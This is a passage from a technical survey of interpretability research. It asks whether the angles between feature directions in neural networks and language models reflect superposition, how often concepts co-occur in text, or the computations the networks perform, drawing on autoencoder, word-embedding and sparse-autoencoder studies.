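Prieto and colleagues first tested the argument on twelve artificial features that behave like the months of the year. For each sample, they picked a month, added random noise to its position in the year, and switched each feature on or off at random, with months near the chosen one more likely to be on. Neighbouring months therefore often occurred together, while opposite months rarely did.

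They then trained autoencoders, networks that compress an input into a narrow layer and reconstruct it, with and without a ReLU on the output. The version with a ReLU has the same design as the toy networks of the first view. Without the ReLU, the network learned the principal components at every width, as theory predicts. With it, the layout depended on the width:

| Dimensions for 12 features | Layout with a ReLU |
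|---|---|
| Fewer than 6 | A circle, as in the network without a ReLU |
| 6 to 10 | Antipodal pairs of months that seldom occur together |
| 12 | All features perpendicular |

Six is also the smallest width at which twelve features fit into antipodal pairs, one per dimension. Once the pairs fit, filtering out negative interference evidently gives a lower error than sharing variance around a circle. A similar change occurred for data with the correlations of a figure of eight or a sphere, where networks with and without a ReLU had similar layouts in two and three dimensions but different ones at larger widths.

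In the paper's terms, overlapping features are in linear superposition if a linear decoder can recover them, and in non-linear superposition if recovery takes a non-linear decoder, such as one with a ReLU. R² measures recovery, and is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for a decoder that does no better than always giving the feature's average. Antipodal pairs are a clear case of non-linear superposition. Shi and colleagues calculate that for two independent on/off features stored as an antipodal pair, the best linear decoder has an R² of 0.5 however rare the features are. A ReLU decoder reaches about 0.95 if each feature is active 5 percent of the time.

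### Ten thousand words from Wikipedia

The main experiments use what Prieto and colleagues call bag-of-words superposition. They took WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and kept its 10,000 most frequent words, leaving out prepositions and other very common function words. Each sample is a list of 10,000 zeros and ones that records which words appear in 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. They trained an autoencoder with a ReLU to compress and reconstruct each list, using 1.62 million samples for training and 180,000 for validation.

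This design combines correlations from real text with features known in advance. Each word's direction is a column of W, so no SAE is needed to estimate it.

With 200 dimensions, words of related meaning formed distinct clusters, including verbs, proper names and sports. The science cluster had separate areas for medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology. The clusters were weaker at 800 dimensions but returned when the researchers added weight decay, as expected from the argument about arrow lengths. The evidence comes from two-dimensional maps made with UMAP, a method designed to keep neighbouring points together. Two other mapping methods gave similar pictures. These maps show which directions are neighbours but not how large their cosines are.

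Words that the network barely represented, with an R² below 0.3, also formed clusters by meaning. The network had placed them along directions they share with related words, but encoded little about each one. Finding a word near related words in activation space is therefore weak evidence that a later layer can tell them apart.

In the Wikipedia data, "January" occurs more often with "February" and "December" than with "August". Principal component analysis gives a circle for both the month columns in the data and the month directions in an autoencoder with 1,000 dimensions. A linear decoder recovered the months with an R² of 0.98, although no two of their directions were perpendicular. The months therefore meet the definition of linear superposition.

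That result alone doesn't show that the overlap helped. Any overlap satisfies the definition, so even a common word whose direction barely overlaps with others would qualify. Comparing each word on its own and in context provides more direct evidence.

The network reconstructed "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members better in context than alone, which would not happen if interference were only harmful. Their R² was near zero when the input contained only the word itself, but above 0.5 on real passages. The surrounding words improved the reconstruction of "Beatles" in 81 percent of the validation samples that contain it.

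"Christmas" is common enough to have a longer arrow, but on its own its reconstructed value was only 0.2 instead of the correct 1. Words such as "December" and "day" raised it, and context also helped in 81 percent of samples here. When all twelve months are present, their contributions nearly cancel, so they don't produce a false "Christmas". Context helped "mbar", a unit of air pressure, in every sample that contained it, with support from words such as "barometric".

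The network still needs thresholds. A passage about the band's members may never use the word "Beatles", and a negative bias stops their names from producing it. The same bias lowers the readout of a word that appears without the words that usually accompany it, so "Christmas" is weaker and the network can't reconstruct "mbar" at all. An unusual combination can therefore hide a concept that is present, even if none of the concepts in it share a direction, because the words that usually strengthen the readout are missing. The hypothesis about attacks doesn't include this kind of failure.

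In a model with 800 dimensions, Prieto and colleagues counted a word as recovered if its score reached 0.5. By that standard, the 522 most frequent words were in linear superposition and 4,073 others were in non-linear superposition. The remaining 5,400 or so presumably fell short with either kind of decoder. These counts don't measure how many words benefit from constructive interference. Some of the 522 may be nearly perpendicular to everything else and so benefit little, while "Beatles" benefits from its context but also relies on a threshold.

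Frequency also affects the layer width at which groups of words separate. At small widths, the months and the first ten Roman numerals both formed ordered patterns. At larger widths, the months became nearly perpendicular to one another, while the rarer numerals kept their pattern. So in a single network, one set of concepts can follow the first view while another still has overlaps that reflect co-occurrence.

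Passage length also matters. Longer samples contained more active words, but fewer principal components were needed to capture 95 percent of the variance, and a linear decoder could reproduce more of the network's output. Using 20 lines or paragraphs per sample therefore favours constructive interference more than a shorter window would. But the main patterns also appeared in OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, with samples half as long.

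### An older result about word embeddings

The idea that co-occurrence shapes geometry comes from research on word embeddings. The program word2vec learns two vectors for each word, one for the word itself and one for its role as context for other words. Training raises the dot product between a word's vector and the context vectors of words that appear near it. For every real pair, it also lowers the dot products of k randomly chosen pairs. In 2014, Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, showed what this training aims at. With enough dimensions, the best dot product between word w and context word c is:

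w · c = log [P(w, c) / (P(w)P(c))] − log k

The first logarithm is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the pair. It is zero if the two words occur together as often as chance predicts and positive if they do so more often. With k = 5, the dot product is positive only for pairs that occur together more than five times as often as chance predicts, so two words can be positively correlated without having a positive overlap.

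If two words never occur together, their PMI is minus infinity, and training pushes their two vectors apart. How strongly it does so depends on how often random sampling produces the pair, which is almost never for two rare words. The formula also compares a word vector with a context vector rather than two word vectors. Levy and Goldberg knew of no formal proof that training gives the word vectors of similar words a large dot product.

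In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) later studied the word vectors themselves. They started from the finding that models like word2vec learn the strongest components of a normalised co-occurrence matrix, whose entries are close to the PMI. How often two months occur together depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. The researchers proved that this symmetry puts the month vectors on a closed loop, which looks like a circle in its two strongest components. In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) extended the proof to other symmetries, including the spherical arrangement of objects in the night sky.

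Karkada and colleagues also removed all co-occurrences between months from a matrix of Wikipedia statistics for 25,000 words. In 1,000-dimensional embeddings, the months still lay on a circle in the right order, and the dot products between them closely matched the removed statistics. Other seasonal words made this possible. "Ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the reverse. A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to recover the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

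The two-word formula treats a pair in isolation, but in a full vocabulary the overlap between two concepts also depends on how often each occurs with every other concept. Two concepts that never occur together can therefore have similar directions if they occur with many of the same other concepts. This reason for overlap differs from the one in the hypothesis, which is that concepts may share directions because no training input penalizes the overlap.

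### How the two views fit together

Both views predict perpendicular directions when there is enough room, and positive overlap between correlated concepts when there isn't. They differ mainly in how they explain that overlap and how much they predict. These differences come from the data, the width of the layer and the penalty on long vectors.

Shi and colleagues give a formula that shows the role of the data. For a linear readout without noise, and with features measured from their averages, the average squared error is

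tr((M − I) Σ (M − I)ᵀ)

where M contains the dot products between readout directions and feature directions, I is the identity matrix, Σ is the covariance matrix of the features, and tr adds up the diagonal entries. M − I describes how far the readouts are from perfect separation, and Σ determines how much each departure costs. In the example with "cat", "dog" and "pet", M is far from I but the error is zero, because the data never vary in the one direction that M deletes. With the same M and three independent features, there would be an error.

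A few components could summarise little of the toy pairs in the first view. Words in the Wikipedia lists have overlapping associations and are only present or absent, so the other words in a passage can supply much more of what the network needs to reconstruct.

The layer's width determines whether the network has to use this information. As the artificial months gained dimensions, their layout changed in a way consistent with the order of preference in the earlier toy networks. Rarer words still overlap at widths where common words have separated, presumably because separating the rarer words lowers the total error by less.

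Finally, the loss in the toy networks did not penalize long feature vectors. With such a penalty, overlap between correlated features can remain useful even at widths where the network could otherwise filter out the interference. Clusters reappeared at 800 dimensions when only the weight decay was changed, which fits this explanation.

For language models, this account suggests that closely associated but fairly rare concepts should have larger positive cosines than common ones. It gives no typical value for the cosine. In the two-word example, the cosine for words that accompany each other half the time ranges from 0.03 to 0.33, depending on the length of the arrows.

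### From the autoencoder to a language model

The autoencoder uses the same matrix to write and read features, whereas language models can learn separate directions for reading. Shi and colleagues calculate the benefit for uncorrelated features whose directions have length 1 and are spread as evenly as possible. The best separate linear readout reduces the error by a factor of n/d, or 12.5 for 10,000 features in 800 dimensions, without changing the angles between the feature directions. Co-occurrence may therefore determine angles less strictly in a language model than in the autoencoder. Prieto and colleagues list networks with separate readouts as future work.

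They also trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. It had two layers and 768 dimensions, and its task was to report, at each position in a text, which of 16,000 vocabulary items had appeared so far. Its directions for these items formed clusters by meaning, and those for the months formed a circle. But this task, like the autoencoder's, still rewards a network for keeping a record of words, and the transformer used the same weights for its input embeddings and its output. A model that predicts the next word may be able to discard many of the words it has read, since it has less need to reconstruct words that have no bearing on what follows.

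Prieto and colleagues also say they have no complete mathematical account of when constructive interference dominates and when filtering does. The argument about arrow lengths shows which arrangement weight decay favors, but not which one a particular language model learns. Finding a circle of months in the model would not be enough to tell, because the same researchers also found circles and maps in networks trained on uncorrelated inputs, where the shapes came from quantities the networks needed for a calculation.

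## Third view: angles reflect meaning and computation, not only packing

Both earlier views assume that a network has more concepts to represent than dimensions, and they explain the arrangement of directions by which overlaps do the least harm. Other researchers think this misses some of the main reasons for the arrangement. Two directions may be close because the concepts have a part in common, or because later layers use their positions in calculations. Either reason would still apply in a layer with more than enough dimensions.

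### The order of the days

Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, uses a thought experiment to argue that the positions of feature directions carry information that a description of the individual features leaves out. Suppose we have a perfect SAE for one layer of a model. We tell a colleague what every feature means, when it is active and how strongly, and add that the directions are a random, nearly perpendicular set. The colleague builds a substitute activation space from this description. If superposition explained everything that matters about the original space, the substitute would be just as useful to a model, but Apollo argues that it would be less useful.

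The main evidence is that language models arrange the days of the week around a circle in calendar order, and do the same with the months. The order is harder to explain than the fact that the days lie close together or share a plane. Packing alone could put seven features at the corners of a heptagon, just as five toy features formed a pentagon, but every order of the days would then pack equally well. Seven items can go around a circle in 360 orders, not counting rotations and mirror images, and twelve items in almost 20 million.

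We could add the cosine of every pair of features to the description, which would determine all the positions except for a rotation of the whole space. But 10,000 features have about 50 million pairs, and a list that long would itself need explaining.

A more radical possibility is that directions are not the model's basic units. A space could place sentences by meaning, so that a sentence about a blue boat lies near sentences about other blue things and other boats. An SAE trained on this space might well find a "blue" direction and a "boat" direction, even though similarity of meaning, not a sum of features, determined each sentence's position.

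The argument works best against the simplest form of superposition, in which features are independent and their positions are arbitrary. Correlations between features already affected the layout of the toy networks, and under the second view, the calendar order comes from text. The order of the days therefore shows that superposition is not a complete explanation, but it doesn't identify what is missing.

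### Features with more than one dimension

One candidate is to drop the assumption that every feature has a single direction. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, allow a feature to be a short list of numbers, and ask when such a list forms a single unit. They call it reducible if we can rotate and shift its coordinates so that they split into two parts, a and b, in one of two ways:

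- The parts are statistically independent, so p(a, b) = p(a)p(b). The latitude and longitude of places might be an example.
- The values form a mixture. On some share of the inputs b is exactly zero, and the remaining inputs lie elsewhere. An example might be the breed of a dog, with a separate direction for each breed.

If no rotation and shift achieves either split, the feature is irreducible. Real activations never fit these definitions exactly, so two scores measure how closely they fit. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between a and b over all rotations. Mutual information measures how much knowing one part reduces uncertainty about the other, and it is zero if they are independent. The mixture index is the largest share of points that lie in a narrow band around a line. An irreducible feature should have a high separability index and a low mixture index.

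To find candidates, Engels and colleagues grouped SAE directions that had high cosine similarity to each other, rebuilt the model's activations from one group at a time, and scored the clouds of points. They compared 1,000 groups in GPT-2 small. The group for weekdays ranked 9th, the one for months 28th, and the one for years of the twentieth century 15th. They had already picked out these three by eye as circles. The months fell to 105th when they combined the scores a second way.

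The scores do not settle whether the weekday circle is a single feature or a mixture. The weekday group had a separability index of 0.95 bits, but nearly half its points fitted inside the band. Seven exact points on a circle would count as a mixture under the strict definition, because a line through any two of them contains two sevenths of the data. The case for a single feature is therefore stronger if positions between the days also have meaning. They do in Mistral 7B, a more capable model, where phrases that place an event very early on a given day lie towards the previous day on the circle, and phrases that place it very late lie towards the next.

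Engels and colleagues therefore revise the superposition hypothesis. In their version, an activation is still a sum of many sparse features, but each feature may occupy a small subspace, and these subspaces are nearly perpendicular to one another. Packing then determines the angles between subspaces, while the angles within a subspace reflect what the feature represents.

This also suggests how an SAE could learn directions with large cosines between them. An SAE with only two directions to cover a circle would need both for almost every point. The sparsity penalty favours many directions spread around the circle, with few active at a time, so neighbouring directions are close together. A group of close SAE directions may therefore represent parts of one feature. Engels and colleagues found few such features that they could interpret, and they do not know whether more exist.

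### Do models calculate with the circle?

A circle in the activations does not prove that the model uses it. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, another post from Apollo Research, gives a simple example. When a network's two inputs always fall on a complicated curve, its activations will show that curve even if the network treats the inputs as unrelated. GPT-2 may be a real case, since it has circles for weekdays and months but correctly answered only 8 of 49 weekday questions, such as "Two days from Monday is", and 10 of 144 month questions.

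Larger models did better, so Engels and colleagues could intervene on them. Llama 3 8B solved 143 of the 144 month problems and Mistral 7B solved 125. The researchers moved the activation at the token for the starting day or month to another position on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. When they moved the activation to arbitrary points in the plane, Mistral's answer depended on the angle.

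These results show that the model reads its starting day or month from the circle, but not that it adds by rotating around the circle. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) later found that a closely related model, Llama 3.1 8B, uses a different method. To work out which month is six months after August, it treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February.

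The main evidence comes from moving activations between prompts. When the researchers moved the relevant part of the activation from a month question into an ordinary addition problem, the model output the predicted sum in more than 60 percent of cases, counting results exactly 100 too high, and it never output a month. At this stage the model also distinguished 9 from 21, although both correspond to September.

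The model does the addition at layer 18, at the last token of the question. The researchers found the month circle at the token for the starting month, but could not reliably find one for the answer at the last token until layers 22 to 25. The circle therefore seems to represent the starting month and the answer, but the model doesn't seem to use it to add.

This calculation still depends on geometry, but it is the geometry of numbers. At layer 18 the model represents the sum on several circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. On the circle with period 10, 4 and 14 have the same position. Feucht and colleagues found these circles with ordinary addition problems, then used them to change the answers to questions about months, weekdays and hours, though they had to amplify the signal tenfold. Just 28 neurons at that layer do most of the calculation, and switching them off lowered accuracy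 on ordinary addition from 95 to 24 percent. How often months occur together in text does not explain a circle with period 10. They studied only addition in one model, so other models or questions may use the calendar circle more directly.

### Presence and value

Prieto and colleagues, who developed the second view, accept that some geometry comes from computation. They distinguish presence-coding features from value-coding features. A presence-coding feature signals to later layers whether a concept is present, for example whether the current token is "cat", and a linear classifier can detect this. A value-coding feature encodes a quantity, such as a coordinate or the cosine of an angle, which can be recovered from the activation h with a linear formula, w · h + b.

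Presence coding does not require any particular angle between two concepts, so the angles come from correlations and a shortage of dimensions. Value coding produces angles directly. Suppose a layer has one direction for "east" and a perpendicular one for "north", and represents each American city by its distance in degrees from the middle of the country. The vectors for Seattle and Portland then have a cosine above 0.99, while those for Seattle and Miami have a cosine of about −0.95. The layer has only two features, which are perpendicular, so nothing is in superposition, although treating each city as a separate feature would make the features appear to overlap extremely.

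Prieto and colleagues trained small networks on two tasks to test whether such structure can arise without correlated inputs. In the first, modular addition, the network received two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and had to give the remainder of their sum after division by 113. In the second, it received two of the 1,000 most populous cities in the United States and had to choose which of eight compass directions leads from one to the other. In both tasks each pair appeared only once in the data, so no number or city was correlated with any other.

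Both networks still developed ordered structures, with circles in the number vectors and a map in the city vectors. A linear formula for predicting a city's coordinates from its vector, fitted on some of the cities, reached an R² of 0.98 on the rest.

They then tested whether the networks relied on these structures by either keeping only the value-coding subspace or removing it. To keep only that subspace, they replaced more than 90 percent of the dimensions with their averages.

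| Part of the vectors kept | Accuracy on city directions | Accuracy on modular addition |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97.94% | 100% |
| Only the value-coding subspace | 93.16% | 93.99% |
| Everything except that subspace | 22.43% | 3.11% |

The networks therefore rely mostly on the coordinates and the circles, but accuracy falls by five or six points without the remaining dimensions.

Even though the inputs are uncorrelated, the answers contain a pattern. Seattle and Portland lie in the same compass direction from most other cities, so a network can solve the task more efficiently by giving them similar vectors. The city task was also designed to reward learning coordinates. The experiments therefore show that a calculation can shape geometry by itself, but not how much of a language model's geometry arises this way.

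### A shared component

Concepts can also have overlapping directions because they have something in common. Dogs and cats are both animals, and if their representations share an "animal" component, a model could apply what it has learned about animals in general to both.

Take three perpendicular directions of length 1, called animal, dog-only and cat-only, and build the two concepts from them:

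v(dog) = √0.2 animal + √0.8 dog-only

v(cat) = √0.2 animal + √0.8 cat-only

The dog-only and cat-only parts are each perpendicular to everything in the other vector, so only the animal parts contribute to the dot product, which is √0.2 × √0.2 = 0.2. Both vectors have length 1, since 0.2 + 0.8 = 1, so the cosine is also 0.2, an angle of about 78 degrees. The cosine does not depend on how often dogs and cats appear together, and would be 0.2 even if no text had ever mentioned both.

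Whether this overlap causes interference depends on the direction later layers read along. The last two columns of the table are rescaled so that a correct positive readout is 1.

| Concept active | Readout along v(cat) | Readout along cat-only | Readout along animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Cat | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A later layer that reads along v(cat) picks up a weak cat signal whenever a dog is present, but one that reads along the cat-only direction does not. The animal readout is correct in both cases. If later layers read along the cat-only direction, the overlap is useful information about dogs and cats, and a measured cosine of 0.2 would exaggerate the risk of confusing them.

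Some evidence for shared components comes from GPT-2. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained a second SAE on the dictionary directions of a first one and found that those directions were often sums of a smaller set of parts. The direction for "Einstein", for example, split into parts for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. The full set of parts accounted for about 55 percent of the variance of the original directions.

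The SAE may have created some of these shared parts. Leask and colleagues describe a model that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can learn six directions, one for each colour and shape, and use two of them to describe a blue square. A larger SAE can learn nine directions, one for each combination, and use only one. The sparsity penalty favours the larger set. If colours and shapes have perpendicular directions of equal length, the SAE directions for "blue square" and "blue circle" have a cosine of 0.5, although no single object activates both. The model itself might use only "blue", "square" and "circle". *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* argues more generally that the activations of one layer do not reveal which description matches the model's own computation.

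### The reply from co-occurrence

Prieto and colleagues accept that their two small networks use value coding, but they do not accept it as the explanation for the month circle. Their bag-of-words autoencoder produced a month circle without having to calculate with months. They conclude that ordinary one-dimensional features can form a circle when correlation arranges them, so a circle is no evidence against such features. They propose checking whether any recognisable structure matches the way the features are active together. The month circle matches, which they take as a sign of superposition, but the city map in their small network does not, which points to value coding.

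Karkada and colleagues extend the reply to years and places. How often two years or two places co-occur again depends mainly on the distance between them, and their word embeddings form curves and maps. A linear formula can recover the dates of historical years from embeddings trained on Wikipedia, and the main components of the embeddings for American states vary gradually across the country, much as they do in a language model. Word embeddings have no later layers, so no calculation inside the model can have shaped them. Finding city coordinates in a language model is therefore weak evidence that the model calculates with them.

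The reply also weakens the distinction between presence and value. Prieto and colleagues define a representation as value-coding if a linear formula can recover the value from it, and a linear formula can recover the year from Karkada and colleagues' embeddings. Prieto and colleagues also suggest that a presence-coding feature might have value-coding components. For example, a city's representation could both identify the city and encode its coordinates.

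The proposed test has a related weakness, which is that a match with co-occurrence shows that text statistics could have produced the structure but doesn't rule out that the model also uses it. The time of year influences which words appear together and also helps predict the next word, so both explanations lead to a circle in the same order, and the shape alone can't show where it came from. Storan and colleagues explain the connection mathematically. Networks trained on modular addition and word embeddings trained on text with cyclic statistics both learn sines and cosines, because both reflect the same symmetry.

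A mismatch is also hard to establish. Karkada and colleagues recovered the month circle after deleting every co-occurrence between months, so comparing only the twelve months could miss the statistics that produce the circle. The correlation also depends on the unit of text. January and February are positively correlated across passages because they often appear in the same article, but a token that names one does not name the other, so they are almost never active together on a single token.

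Text statistics about word forms also don't separate a word's different meanings, so a word embedding gives "May" one vector whether it means the month or the verb. Karkada and colleagues found that when a prompt makes clear that "May" is the month, a language model's month representations become more circular from layer to layer. They say their theory does not explain this. The model evidently uses the context to move the word towards the position that fits its meaning.

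### Same vectors, different predictions

Part of the disagreement is about how to describe the same vectors. Twelve month directions in one plane can be called twelve overlapping features or twelve values of one two-dimensional feature. Either way, if they are evenly spaced, neighbouring months have a cosine of 0.87 and opposite months have a cosine of −1.

Shared components have the same problem. Any two directions of length 1 with a cosine of 0.2 can be written as a common part of length √0.6 plus or minus a difference of length √0.4, so finding a common part is guaranteed. Calling it "animal" is a real claim only if the same part also appears in "horse" and "rabbit", or if changing it alters the model's output about animals in general.

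The views differ on what should happen in a wider layer. In the autoencoders of the second view, the months became nearly perpendicular once the layer was wide enough. Value coding and shared components should remain, since they don't result from a shortage of dimensions. But their persistence would not rule out co-occurrence as an explanation, since word embeddings match co-occurrence statistics most closely when they have plenty of dimensions.

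Interventions distinguish the accounts better. A point halfway between Monday and Tuesday should mean that both are partly present if weekdays are separate presence features, but a time between them if weekdays are values of one feature. The positions of "very early" and "very late" in Mistral fit the second account. Doubling the strength of a presence feature should make the concept more pronounced, whereas doubling a cosine gives a different value, possibly one that no angle has as its cosine.

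The effect of an unseen combination would also depend on how the concepts are arranged. Suppose an input activates both Monday and Wednesday on an evenly spaced weekday circle. Their vectors sum to one that points exactly at Tuesday, so a layer that reads the angle would get the wrong day. If an input activates both dog and cat, the two remain distinct despite their overlapping directions, as long as later layers read the dog-only and cat-only parts.

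## Do the angles measured in language models follow co-occurrence?

The first link of the hypothesis is that training gives positively correlated concepts directions with a cosine somewhat above zero. To test this on a language model, researchers have to estimate, for each pair of concepts, the cosine between their directions and how often the two occur together, but few outsiders have a model's training data. Two studies from 2026 measured overlap between directions in some detail but did not measure co-occurrence.

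### Angles between scales of meaning

Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, compared angles with human judgements from a survey. The 1,750 respondents, roughly representative of the US population, rated 360 words on scales such as beautiful–ugly and soft–hard. Each word received about 24 ratings on each of the 32 scales in the analysis.

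For the models, Kozlowski and Boutyline built one direction per scale, which they call a semantic axis. They took ten pairs of antonyms for each scale, such as good and bad or great and terrible, and put each word into four short prompts, for example a request to define it. They averaged the activations to get one vector per word, subtracted one antonym's vector from the other's in each pair, and averaged the ten differences. The main results come from layer 8 of Llama 3.2 3B and layer 40 of Llama 3.1 70B, and two Qwen3 models gave similar results.

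The cosines between the axes closely tracked the correlations between the scales in the survey. If people tend to rate the same words as both beautiful and soft, the two axes tend to have a positive cosine. The axes also overlapped far more than random directions would. The first three principal components of the 32 axes captured more than 45 percent of their variance in the 3B model and more than 33 percent in the 70B model, compared with about 9 percent if the axes were perpendicular. If the axes have equal length, these shares imply a root-mean-square cosine of at least 0.22 in the 3B model and 0.15 in the 70B model, compared with 0.02 and 0.01 for random directions.

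When Kozlowski and Boutyline moved a word's activation along one axis, the model's answers about that word also changed on other scales, and they changed more on scales whose axes had a larger cosine with the first. These side effects were much weaker in the 70B model, but so were the intended effects.

The study is good evidence that directions in language models overlap far more than by chance, in a pattern that people would recognise. It is weaker evidence that this overlap follows co-occurrence. An axis is the difference between two opposites, so the sign of a cosine depends on which end of each scale counts as positive, and the angle between two axes is not the angle between two concepts such as "December" and "Christmas". More importantly, two explanations fit the result equally well. The beautiful and soft axes may overlap because texts about beautiful things often mention soft ones,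 or because both words express approval.

### What happens when a penalty removes overlap

Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, took an SAE with 65,536 features, placed after layer 13 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B, and trained four versions of it further on mathematics problems. Three versions had a penalty on the squared dot products between dictionary directions. They then repeatedly drew 1,024 features that were active on test problems and summed the squared dot products over all pairs. The sum was highest without the penalty and fell as the penalty grew. They conclude that features do not tend towards perpendicular directions unless something pushes them there.

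This comparison shows that there was some overlap to remove, but not that the overlap had any particular pattern. Even 1,024 random directions in the model's 2,304 dimensions would have a total overlap of about 227, so only the excess over that figure would need an explanation.

The effect on performance is more informative. Miller and colleagues lightly fine-tuned the language model with each version of the SAE in place, so that all information passed through the dictionary at that layer. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, did not fall significantly as the penalty increased. If constructive interference were essential on this narrow range of text, a strong penalty should have lowered accuracy, so the model did not need all the overlap that an ordinary SAE finds there.

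### Features that are active together

The most direct test of the first link compares the cosine between two SAE features with how often both are active. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, made this comparison for an SAE with about 16,000 features at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They ran 50,000 documents through the model in blocks of 256 tokens and recorded which features became active in each block. Their best measure of co-occurrence was the phi coefficient, which is the ordinary correlation coefficient for two yes-or-no variables:

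φ = (p₁₁p₀₀ − p₁₀p₀₁) / √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁₁ is the share of blocks with both features, p₀₀ the share with neither, p₁₀ and p₀₁ the shares with only one, and p₁ and p₂ the overall frequencies of the two features. If each feature is active in 10 percent of blocks, φ is 0 when both are active in 1 percent of blocks, as expected by chance, and 0.44 when both are active in 5 percent.

The researchers sorted the features into a few large groups in two ways, once by co-occurrence and once by cosine similarity. The two groupings agreed more than chance would predict, by 954 standard deviations. A simple classifier could also predict a feature's co-occurrence group from its direction, scoring 74 standard deviations higher than it did with random directions. These figures show that the relation is very unlikely to be due to chance, but they don't measure its strength. The groups are also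 very coarse. When the features were split into two groups, one contained features for code and mathematics and the other contained features for English prose, which is little evidence of whether "December" lies near "Christmas".

In a finer comparison in an appendix, Li and colleagues found each feature's nearest neighbours by cosine and calculated φ for each pair. Pairs with higher cosines had higher φ, and the relation was clearer at layer 12 than at layer 0. This is the best support for the first link in a language model, but it shows only that features with similar directions tend to be active in the same blocks. A feature may also share blocks with hundreds of others whose directions are far from its own, and the first link is a claim about those pairs too.

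Block size also matters, because two features, such as those for January and February, can share many blocks of 256 tokens but almost never be active on the same token. Co-occurrence within a block is therefore closer to a measure of shared topic than of possible interference.

Leask and colleagues compared features from two SAEs of different sizes, both trained on GPT-2. For pairs with a cosine above 0.5, the cosine accounted for 87 percent of the variation in how similarly the two features activated. This result provides little evidence about different concepts, because features with such a high cosine, taken from two SAEs of the same model, often represent the same concept.

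*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) compared the cosine between features with their similarity in meaning for 95,206 pairs of features from 136 SAEs. A language model wrote a short explanation of each feature from the passages in which it was most active, and a second program measured how similar the explanations were. On average, similarity rose steadily with the cosine, and the relation was positive in 96 percent of the SAEs. But this measure of meaning also reflects co-occurrence, because two features that often appear in the same passages would receive similar explanations even if they stood for different things.

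### Offsets and uneven spread

For most language models, it is wrong to compare a cosine with the usual baseline of random directions spread evenly around zero. *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts* (Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal, 2026) summarises earlier work showing that activations cluster in a narrow cone, mainly because a few dimensions have very large values, often linked to how common a token is. If a researcher estimates each concept's direction by averaging the activations of texts about it, every estimate contains the same offset.

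Suppose two unrelated concepts have perpendicular directions of length 1, and the estimate of each direction also contains a common vector of length λ, perpendicular to both. The two estimates then have a dot product of λ², and each has squared length 1 + λ², so the cosine between them is λ²/(1 + λ²).

| Length of the shared offset | Cosine between two unrelated concepts |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.06 |
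| 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.9 |

An offset half as long as the concept's own direction is thus enough to produce a cosine that would look like strong support for the first link. Kozlowski and Boutyline's method cancels any such offset by subtracting antonyms. SAEs instead have a decoder bias that can represent the average activation, so the dictionary directions don't have to. This seems to work. *A Universal Vibe?* (2026), a study of informal language, drew 1,000 random SAE features at each of two layers and found mean cosines of 0.0007 and 0.0014. For a large set of directions of length 1, the mean cosine is about equal to the squared length of their average, so any common component was shorter than 0.04.

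Subtracting the mean by hand can create new errors. If a researcher subtracts the average of the twelve month vectors from each of them, the resulting vectors add up to zero. If they also have equal lengths, the average cosine between different months is −1/11, or about −0.09, whatever the model has learned. The average of many animal word vectors also contains whatever animals have in common, so subtracting it removes that shared component along with the offset.

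Directions can also be spread unevenly without any offset. Li and colleagues found that a small number of dimensions account for a disproportionate share of the variation among SAE directions, most strongly in the middle layers. This makes chance cosines between unrelated directions larger. For example, if a tenth of the dimensions held half the variation, the typical cosine would be about 1.7 times as large as if the variation were spread evenly. Comparing a pair with randomly drawn features from the same dictionary, as Li and colleagues did for φ, avoids this problem.

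### Overlap that the SAE creates

Correlations between concepts let an SAE rebuild activations with fewer active features, so the angles between its features can reflect co-occurrence even when the model's own directions are perpendicular. Suppose a model stores "ski", "sledge" and "snow" in perpendicular directions, but the SAE has no feature for "snow". Half the passages about skis also mention snow, as do half of those about sledges. The SAE then has the lowest error if it adds half of the "snow" direction to both its "ski" and "sledge" directions. The cosine between the two is (0.5 × 0.5)/(1 + 0.25) = 0.2 in the SAE, compared with 0 in the model.

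*SynthSAEBench* (2026) trained SAEs on artificial activations with known features. As the correlations between features grew stronger, nearly every type of SAE explained more of the variance, though correlation had less effect than the amount of superposition. According to the paper, this is consistent with earlier evidence that SAEs reconstruct activations better by mixing correlated features.

The number of features in the dictionary can change the angles just as much. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compared features for words that begin with "a", or with "a" and a particular second letter, in Gemini SAEs of two sizes. The median cosine between these features was 0.14 in the SAE with 32,768 features and 0.008 in the one with 131,072. The larger SAE also had twice as many features active at a time. Depending on which SAE they used, a researcher could have concluded that related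 features overlap substantially or that they are almost perpendicular.

A large SAE may instead split one concept into several features. It might have one feature for "December" in dates and another for "December" in stories, which share a direction but are never active together. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, proved that even an SAE that reconstructs activations exactly can contain two features with a cosine of 1 that are never active together, or two with a cosine of 0 that always are. Exact reconstruction therefore doesn't force cosines to rise with co-activation. But mixing can strengthen the measured relation between cosine and co-activation, and splitting can weaken it, whatever the angles in the model itself.

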